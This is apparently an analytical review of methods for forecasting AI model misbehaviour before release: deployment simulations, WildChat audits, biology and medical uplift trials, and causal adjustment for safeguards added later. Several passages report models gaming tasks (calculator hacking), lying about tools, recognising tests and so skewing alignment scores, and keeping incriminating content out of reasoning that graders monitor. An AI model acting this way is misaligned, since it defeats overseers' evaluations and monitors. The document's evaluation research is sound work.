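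A developer deciding on a release doesn't know which rates will change, so it wants to know how far to trust a predicted change. Judging roughly from the rates in the paper's appendix, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in about 12 of the 27 cases that Challenging Prompts covers. The direction was right in 10 of those and the real change was that large in 7, which is still useful but less impressive than 92%.

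Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, covering 20 categories in each of three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation comes from stable differences between categories, such as fabricated facts always being far more common than extremism. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories in the table in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Both were off by a factor of about 1.5 in the median category. The paper reports the same median error for all its simulations.

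For the formal comparisons, Williams and colleagues used a penalty based on how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast p were correct. With K flagged replies out of N, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

The same proportional mistake adds about 70 times as much to the penalty for fabricated facts as for extremism, because fabricated facts are about 70 times as common. The rule therefore gives more weight to accuracy about frequent misbehaviour, regardless of severity.

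The simulation had a lower penalty than the score-based forecast in 6 of the 9 categories. To test whether its average advantage could be due to chance, the researchers recalculated the average for all 512 possible combinations of signs on the nine differences. In 24 of these, the average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as in the real data, which gives p = 24/512, or 0.047. Nearly all the advantage comes from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. Dropping any one of these categories from the test raises p to 0.09.

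The simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average penalty (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, where any bias in the simulation makes it less accurate than the no-change forecast. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting those categories favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly where rates changed.

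The forecasts also have a complicated history. Williams and colleagues registered a first version publicly on 6 March 2026, around the time of the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the GPT-5.4 results. After looking, they found a mistake in the score-based forecasts and a wrongly copied rate for GPT-5.2, and corrected both, which made the rivals stronger:

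| Version | p-value against scores | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 20 April | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

They say that the final 0.047 is not a confirmatory result. The March version shows what the simulation could offer at the time of the release decision, and it did not clearly beat either rival. For harassment, the first forecast was closer to the measured rate of 63.4 per 100,000 than the revised forecast of 36.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave that first forecast as about 47 per 100,000, with the real rate expected to be lower because other safeguards would catch some replies.

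The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no entirely new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 3 per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Their automated search found nothing new. This result supports the prediction only if the search reliably catches anything that appears ten times, which they assumed. The search would have found calculator hacking before release if run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behaviour, identified in hindsight.

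### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by having GPT-5.4 also answer messages from its own deployment:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

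The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same simulator on two sets of conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in the mix of conversations. The second factor compares simulated and real replies to the same mix, so it measures the effect of flaws in the simulator. The two can offset each other, for example when the simulator halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

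Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging for forecasts of releases like GPT-5.4, whose users probably asked for much the same things as before. It is weak evidence about forecasts for a model with a major new ability, because people could use such a model in ways that no old conversation contains.

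The mix of conversations also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the older models and found that the rate in a typical category varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Switching models mattered more only in the categories with the largest changes. They therefore favoured using the most recent conversations, but noted that the comparison is confounded because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment.

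If the rate of harassment doubles one week, users may have started making different requests, or a new system prompt may have changed how the model answers the same requests. Using recent conversations in the simulation helps capture only the change in requests. Capturing the change in answers requires running the simulation with the current system prompt. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replaying one fixed set of conversations under each week's prompt. Weekly rates also vary by chance. The GPT-5.2 data average about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in most weeks.

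OpenAI has since changed how it reports these forecasts. For GPT-5.6, it compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of comparing a simulation with real use. If the simulator multiplies every model's rate by the same wrong factor, that factor cancels. In the GPT-5.4 data, the simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, while its real rate was 56.0. Multiplying 56.0 by the ratio of the two simulations, 36.5/37.6, gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the same correction makes the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110, so the factor evidently differs between models.

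In the simulation described in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms and had affected the two models differently. If so, the error was differential, and comparing one simulation with another would not remove it.

By July 2026 the simulator had improved. When GPT-5.5 answered conversations from its own deployment, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. This comparison tests the simulator but not the effect of a changing mix of conversations. OpenAI reported that it could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making it.

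### Tests that models recognise as tests

Another advantage of replaying real conversations over using handcrafted tests is that the model has little reason to think it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every group of traditional tests, including coding benchmarks and mathematics exams, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The model seemed to rely on obvious features of the tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

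Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Recognising a test biases a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and even then the error may be correctable. Suppose two models misbehave in 8% of conversations they take to be real and never in ones they take to be tests. If both recognise half of a test's prompts, both score 4%, which is half their true rate. A regression fitted to past models would then correct the error by doubling the score.

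The error becomes differential when models differ in how often they recognise tests or in how they react when they do. If the newer model recognises 95% of the prompts, it scores 0.4% and appears ten times better than the older model, although both behave identically in use. A regression based on older models would then predict a deployment rate for the newer model that is far too low.

According to OpenAI, awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's own o3. The news outlet Transformer reported that mentions of being evaluated were much more frequent in the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than in its predecessor's. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its own tests of the model less useful. Models may also recognise tests more often than their reasoning shows.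 Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Replayed chats largely avoid the problem, but it is harder to avoid with agents. A coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested the simulation on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, asking a grader based on GPT-5.4 to pick the real record from a pair. At first, the grader mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only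 access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger use of this method, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the grader relied on that reasoning, as OpenAI's graders for deceptive behaviour often do, it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. Some of the reduction in flags could then come from the grader being less sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour.

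### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations between people and older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

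*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of them. Within a category, the models' ranking by WildChat rate had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the older models in those conversations did not do this. An outside auditor might therefore find a model's most common problems this way, but the estimated rates would be imprecise.

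Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. That makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it included doubts.

The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll say errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. However, they report an average error of only 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour, a group made up mostly of these six categories, so the two figures presumably use different kinds of average.

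Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged any behaviour it classified as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and for these the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This surprised Sheahan and Carroll, because WildChat consists of ordinary requests. They suggest that both tests may partly measure general quality, such as following instructions and handling uncertainty. Release dates could also explain some of the agreement, since newer models tended to do better on both. They had real rates of misbehaviour only for OpenAI's models, so they could not check either cross-company ranking against behaviour in deployment.

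## Trials in which people used models that had scored well

OpenAI's forecasts and the WildChat rankings cover only the model's replies. A randomised trial can measure what people then do with those replies. Researchers randomly assign who gets to use a model, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and then compare what each group achieves. Two such trials came out in February 2026, and both used models that had scored very well on tests of knowledge.

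### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Scores like this raised the fear that a model could help an amateur do dangerous laboratory work. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks relevant to biosecurity. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

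Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

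The result is more informative in absolute terms. A standard approximation puts the difference between the groups between −10 and +7 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for. It also counts against the forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected from 77 biology experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 27% with models and 12% without. But a small absolute gain can matter when the harm is rare and severe. Doubling the odds would raise successes from 66 to 123 per 1,000 attempts, and this trial would have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three.

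There were signs that the models helped with parts of the work. On one core task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of people without them (P = 0.059), and people with models generally got further through the steps of each task. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with models as without, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

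Models from the same period made a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The trial was only partly randomised, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between the two conditions. The models alone often beat the novices using them. On one virology test, for example, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

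*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the laboratory trial, including a task that began with a planning step participants could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as getting this step right because the materials they requested included the correct ones. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, along with the participants' lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if the trial were repeated, but how much larger is unknown.

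### Members of the public with a medical problem

The second trial was much bigger and tested an everyday use of the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses.

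The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Relevant conditions per person's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
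| Control group | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

People with a model named a relevant condition in about a third of their answers. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a rate near 47%. There was no detectable difference in how often the groups chose the right course of action, which they did in about 43% of all answers. The reported test statistics imply that each model's group was within two percentage points of the control group. With 600 responses per group, a true difference would have to be about 8 points for a comparison like this to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or slightly larger given that most people answered twice. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of 3 or 4 points.

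The drop from about 95% for the models alone to a third for their users probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors long answers, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of a course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick exactly one. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56%, 13 points above the people using them.

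All three models are now old. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI says it has phased out the tested model and that its current models answer health questions significantly better, citing internal data. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers responds that studies of newer models in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. Both could be true, because a model's answers can improve without people getting better at asking for them or acting on them.

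### The user as a mediator

A chatbot that just gives advice can affect someone's health only through what that person asks, reads and does. In a causal diagram, the user's behaviour is a mediator between the model and the outcome.

In the medical trial, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation, partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the user's first description was incomplete, and only seven of those users later added some of the missing details. Small omissions could greatly change the advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

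At least half of the time that a model mentioned a relevant condition, the person's answer still didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people listed, 39% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Comparing only people who described their symptoms equally well would bias an estimate of the total effect of giving people a model. Suppose that 40% of model A's users describe all their symptoms, while model B asks follow-up questions and gets full descriptions from 80%. With either model, 60% of people who give a full description choose the right care, and so do 20% of the rest. Overall, 36% of A's users and 52% of B's choose correctly. This difference disappears among people who gave equally full descriptions, because B's advantage comes entirely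 from getting more people to describe all their symptoms.

The adjustment can make the better model look worse. If A gets full descriptions only from careful people, while B also gets them from careless ones, B's users in the full-description group are more likely than A's to misread the advice. A full description is a collider because it depends on both the model and the person.

The same problem affects the laboratory trial, where 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan (41%) succeeded. Those 29 were probably more able than average, so giving everyone a correct plan might have produced a lower rate. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more were not detectably better at one of the core tasks, and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. This evidence is weak, because people who are struggling may ask for more help. The interval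 was also wide, with heavier use multiplying the odds of success by between 0.71 and 2.73.

To know which step to fix, a developer needs to separate the effects of how people question the model, read its answers and act on them. But random assignment only determines who gets a model. Careful and careless users may still differ in other ways, so separating the steps requires further assumptions about what else affects both people's behaviour and their results.

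### Offering a model and using it

In a trial, some people who are offered a model don't use it, and some people in the control group use it anyway. An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the model, so it estimates the effect of the assignment. Suppose that offering people a model raises their success rate from 20% to 26%, that 60% of them use it, and that nobody uses it without the offer. The effect of the offer is 6 percentage points. If the offer does nothing for people who ignore it, the whole gain comes from the 60% who used the model, and the effect of use among them is 6 / 0.6, or 10 percentage points.

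The effect of the offer is usually closer to what a developer needs, because releasing a model is an offer to the public. Hong and colleagues estimated this effect in their main analysis, counting the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the model group's advantage on one core task became statistically significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). However, people who are failing may stop coming, so having a model could have affected who attended regularly. Both groups had 64 regular attenders, which makes a large bias less likely.

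Bean and colleagues required people in the model groups to consult the model at least once per scenario, and they describe their result as the effect of instructing people to use one. At home, by contrast, people can ignore a chatbot when they already know what to do, and those who choose to consult one may be better at using it. Similarly, someone determined to misuse a model might work harder at it than a paid participant with four hours of training.

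*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such trials as measuring the effect of "AI access or use", so a researcher still has to specify which. It warns about control groups that secretly use models, people who ignore their instructions, and models that change during a trial. In the laboratory trial, four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. The guidance also recommends fixing the model versions, but Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out. This is closer to what people would have outside a trial, but it makes it harder to connect the result to any one model's score.

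The guidance sets a strict P-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The laboratory trial's most favourable task result would not meet it, but the control group's advantage at naming conditions in the medical trial (P < 0.001) would.

### What the trials show about scores

Both trials estimate the effect of having a model versus not having one. Neither can provide much evidence about how much better people do when the model scores higher. Suppose 43% of people succeed without a model, 38% with a model that scores 50, and 48% with one that scores 90. The effect of access, averaged across the two models, is then zero, even though the success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the higher-scoring model.

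Estimating that relationship requires many models. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models, so it provides only one combined result. The medical trial provides three results, one for each model, and the order of the models depends on the measure. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions on its own, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most. Some of these differences could be due to chance. With three models, a correlation would have to be at least 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

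Bean and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions matched to the ten scenarios. Exam accuracy was largely unrelated to users' results, and in several cases accuracy above 80% coincided with user success below 20%. This comparison mostly shows whether models do better on exam questions about the topics where people succeed, and it is noisy because one topic had only six questions. The trials show that a high score doesn't guarantee a benefit to the people using the model, but applying their estimates to a new model requires further assumptions.

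Even these trials do not measure harm directly. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. The median forecast for the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold difference in laboratory success to only about double the risk.

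### Simulated users

Researchers could test many more models by replacing the people with language models that play them. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and the companies released four new frontier models while it was running, according to the METR post. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In that time, a simulated patient could consult dozens of models with the same symptoms and instructions, enough to estimate how results change with scores.

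Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real people, choosing the right course of action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61%. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

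The simulation still carried a little information about which scenarios were hard. Across the ten scenarios, real GPT-4o users' accuracy on the course of action rose by 0.33 points for each point of simulated accuracy, give or take 0.25. For the other two models, the relationship was no stronger and could have been chance. For naming conditions, no model showed any sign of a relationship. Random error in the simulated scores can't explain much of the weak relationship for the course of action, because repeated simulations nearly always agreed.

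These results count against only one simulator, an old model with a short prompt. A simulator trained on real conversations might leave out the details that real patients leave out and ignore the advice that they ignore. Its developers would still have to check it repeatedly against trials with people, because people change how they use models. The METR post proposes something similar for biology tests, with trials perhaps twice a year to validate the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. Periodic trials suit models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release, but not models whose release nobody can reverse.

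## Safeguards added between the test and the release

A company that tightens a model's safeguards after testing it changes the harm the test was supposed to predict. The same problem arises in medicine, where patients often start treatment after a doctor has measured their risk. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its developers excluded people who already took statins, drugs that lower this risk, but kept people in the data who started them during the ten years. A person's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar people in the data soon began taking statins. A doctor who reads this prediction as the risk without treatment may wrongly decide not to prescribe statins.

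Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, simulated the effect of this mistake. In one scenario, about half of the patients were on an effective treatment at each of two points in time, and the rule was to treat anyone whose risk without treatment exceeded 40%. A method that accounted for later treatment selected 29.2% of patients, compared with 2.9% for a forecast that ignored treatment and 14.9% for one built only on patients who were untreated at the start. The gap would be smaller for a rarer or weaker treatment.

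### Four questions a forecast can answer

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines four meanings of "a patient's risk" when treatment can start later. Below, T is the time of the event, V is the time treatment starts, X is what the forecaster knows at the outset, and t is the length of time the forecast covers.

| Treatment of later treatment | Quantity | Medical example | Equivalent for an AI release |
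|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $P(T \le t \mid X)$ | Risk of a heart attack, whether or not the person starts statins | How likely is serious harm if developers add safeguards as they do now? |
| Composite | $P(\min(T,V) \le t \mid X)$ | Risk of a heart attack or of needing a procedure to prevent one | How likely is it that the model causes serious harm or receives an added safeguard? |
| While untreated | $P(T \le t,\ T < V \mid X)$ | Risk of dying on the waiting list for a liver | How likely is serious harm before anyone adds a safeguard? |
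| Hypothetical | $P(T^{V=\infty} \le t \mid X)$ | Chance of pregnancy if IVF did not exist | How likely is serious harm if nobody ever adds a safeguard? |

Van Geloven and colleagues estimated all four risks for 2,045 Dutch patients who had just started dialysis, with death as the event and a kidney transplant as the treatment. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the ten-year risk of death was 43% if transplants continued as before. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%, and the risk of death if nobody received a transplant was 59–62%. The composite risk was 95%, so 5% of such patients would still be alive and without a transplant after ten years.

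The range of 59–62% comes from four versions of the analysis and understates the uncertainty. The most thorough versions adjusted for age, type of dialysis, other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If surgeons also favoured patients who were fitter in ways the records did not capture, all four versions would overestimate the risk without transplants.

Published forecasts often do not state which question they answer. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. Five stopped following patients at transplant, which implicitly targets the hypothetical risk, but none explained this or discussed the assumption it needs. Three ignored transplants and counted the deaths that came after them. Three excluded patients who went on to receive a transplant, although nobody can identify those patients when making a forecast. The other five did not mention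 how they handled transplants, so a reader cannot tell what their predicted risks mean.

Each of the four risks can be useful for AI deployment. An insurer that expects current practice to continue needs the risk that ignores later safeguards. A team planning staff for emergency fixes may want the composite risk, and a team that wants to know how much damage occurs before a fix arrives needs the risk while untreated. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards at all needs the hypothetical risk. The other three depend on how developers currently behave, so they can become wrong if developers change their behavior in response to them.

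Van Geloven and colleagues report that some statisticians object to hypothetical risks and would rather "stick to this world". The objection is partly reasonable for AI, since a company may never intend to release a model without any protection. But someone who steals the model's weights or gets around its filter has access to something close to the unprotected model. The hypothetical risk also bears on how much the company should spend on keeping the filter working.

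### Findings that result from the trait and prompt the safeguards

The hypothetical risk is difficult to estimate because developers choose safeguards based on what they learn after the test, when expert testers and early customers use the model and report problems. Let L stand for whether this limited use produced serious findings. Serious findings are more likely for a model that readily complies with harmful requests, so L is a mediator between the tested trait and harm. L also confounds the effect of the safeguards, because serious findings lead developers to add safeguards and are also associated with more harm.

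HIV treatment has the same structure, as Lin, McGrath and colleagues (2019) explain in *gfoRmula*, a paper on software for such problems. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts death and influences whether doctors start antiretroviral drugs. Earlier treatment also changes the count.

If the analysis omits L, the estimated effect of the safeguards remains confounded. Adjusting for L as an ordinary control variable blocks the part of the trait's effect that passes through L, and can also create a false association if something else influences L, as Igelström and colleagues note.

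### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of 2,000 models have a bad evaluation score. Limited use produces serious findings for 60% of the models with bad scores and 20% of the rest. Developers add safeguards to 75% of the models with serious findings and 25% of those without. Without safeguards, 40% of models with serious findings and 10% of the others cause harm. Safeguards halve both rates.

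| Score | Serious findings | Safeguards | Models | Models that cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Yes | Yes | 450 | 90 |
| Bad | Yes | No | 150 | 60 |
| Bad | No | Yes | 100 | 5 |
| Bad | No | No | 300 | 30 |
| Good | Yes | Yes | 150 | 30 |
| Good | Yes | No | 50 | 20 |
| Good | No | Yes | 200 | 10 |
| Good | No | No | 600 | 60 |

In this example, safeguards halve the harm rate, from 40% to 20% among models with serious findings and from 10% to 5% among the rest. But 135 of the 900 protected models cause harm (15.0%), almost the same rate as the 170 of 1,100 unprotected ones (15.5%), because two-thirds of the protected models had serious findings, compared with 18% of the unprotected ones. Across all the models, 40% had serious findings, so the harm rate would be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%, if developers protected every model, and 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10%, or 22%, if they protected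 none.

The difference in harm between bad-scoring and good-scoring models also depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Bad score | Good score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, with safeguards as they are | 18.5% | 12.0% | 6.5 points |
| Only the models without safeguards | 20.0% | 12.3% | 7.7 points |
| Models with the same findings | Equal | Equal | 0 |
| All models, if none had safeguards | 28.0% | 16.0% | 12.0 points |

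The crude difference of 6.5 points compares bad-scoring and good-scoring models regardless of the safeguards added later. It is smaller than 12 points because developers added safeguards to 55% of the bad-scoring models but only 35% of the good-scoring ones, and because safeguards prevent more harm in models that would otherwise cause more.

Looking only at unprotected models doesn't solve the problem, because developers had already protected most of the bad-scoring models with serious findings. The bad-scoring models left unprotected were therefore safer than bad-scoring models overall: two-thirds had no serious findings, compared with 40% of the whole group.

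Adjusting for L makes the difference disappear, because in this example the score is related to harm only through the findings. Zero is correct for a developer who already knows the findings and wonders whether the score adds any information about harm, but wrong for one who has just finished the test and has no findings yet.

The gap between bad-scoring and good-scoring models depends even more on whether it is measured by the composite risk or the while-untreated risk, although both come from the same records. The composite risk, the share of models that either receive safeguards or cause harm, is 64% for bad-scoring models and 43% for good-scoring ones, a difference of 21 points. The while-untreated risk, the share that cause harm without safeguards in place, is 9% for bad-scoring models and 8% for good-scoring ones, a difference of 1 point.

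### Calculating the harm without safeguards

The g-formula works out what would have happened to each group of models if developers had never added safeguards. It takes the harm rate among unprotected models with each kind of finding, then averages these rates using how common the findings are in the whole group. With S for the score, A for safeguards (1 if present, 0 if absent) and Y for harm:

$$E[Y(0) \mid S=s] = \sum_{l} E[Y \mid S=s,\, L=l,\, A=0]\; P(L=l \mid S=s)$$

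For bad-scoring models, this gives 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.28. For good-scoring models, it gives 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.16. The difference is 12 percentage points.

Ordinary adjustment for L compares bad-scoring and good-scoring models as if they had the same findings. The g-formula keeps the more serious findings that bad-scoring models have and changes only the safeguards.

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer by making the unprotected models represent the whole group. Only one in four models with serious findings went unprotected, so each of them counts as four. Three in four models without serious findings went unprotected, so each counts as 4/3. For the bad-scoring models:

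- The 150 unprotected models with serious findings count as 600, and their 60 harms as 240.
- The 300 unprotected models without serious findings count as 400, and their 30 harms as 40.

That makes 280 harms among 1,000 models, or 28%. For the good-scoring models, the group of 50 unprotected models counts as 200 and the group of 600 counts as 800. The harms in each group count as 80, which makes 160 harms among 1,000 models, or 16%.

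Analysts often use these weights to fit a marginal structural model, which describes how the average potential outcome depends on the treatment. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, warn against treating them as the same. The model states what the analyst wants to know, and weighting is one way to estimate it. With S equal to 1 for a bad score, the model for the example is

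$$E[Y(a) \mid S=s] = 0.16 + 0.12\,s - 0.08\,a - 0.06\,s\,a$$

Setting a to 0 gives the 12-point difference. Setting it to 1, so that every model has safeguards, gives 14% and 8%, a 6-point difference. A statement about how much more harm bad-scoring models cause is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the safeguards.

Both methods use L to correct the historical records, but the resulting forecast can be made from the score alone, which matters because the developer doesn't know L at the time of the test. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, formally separate the variables used for correction from those used for prediction. They suggest weighting when the analyst understands how people chose the treatment, or when the outcome is very rare, and the g-formula when the analyst understands what produces the outcome. Weighting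 would often be the better choice here, because serious harms are rare and developers sometimes document their decisions.

Weighting can be very unstable with few models. If the example had 40 models instead of 2,000, only one good-scoring model would have serious findings and no safeguards. Weighting would count that model as four of the 20 good-scoring ones, so their estimated harm rate would be 20 percentage points higher if it caused harm than if it didn't. The g-formula would have the same problem, because it would estimate the harm rate for models of that kind from that one model.

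### Borrowing the safeguards' effect from elsewhere

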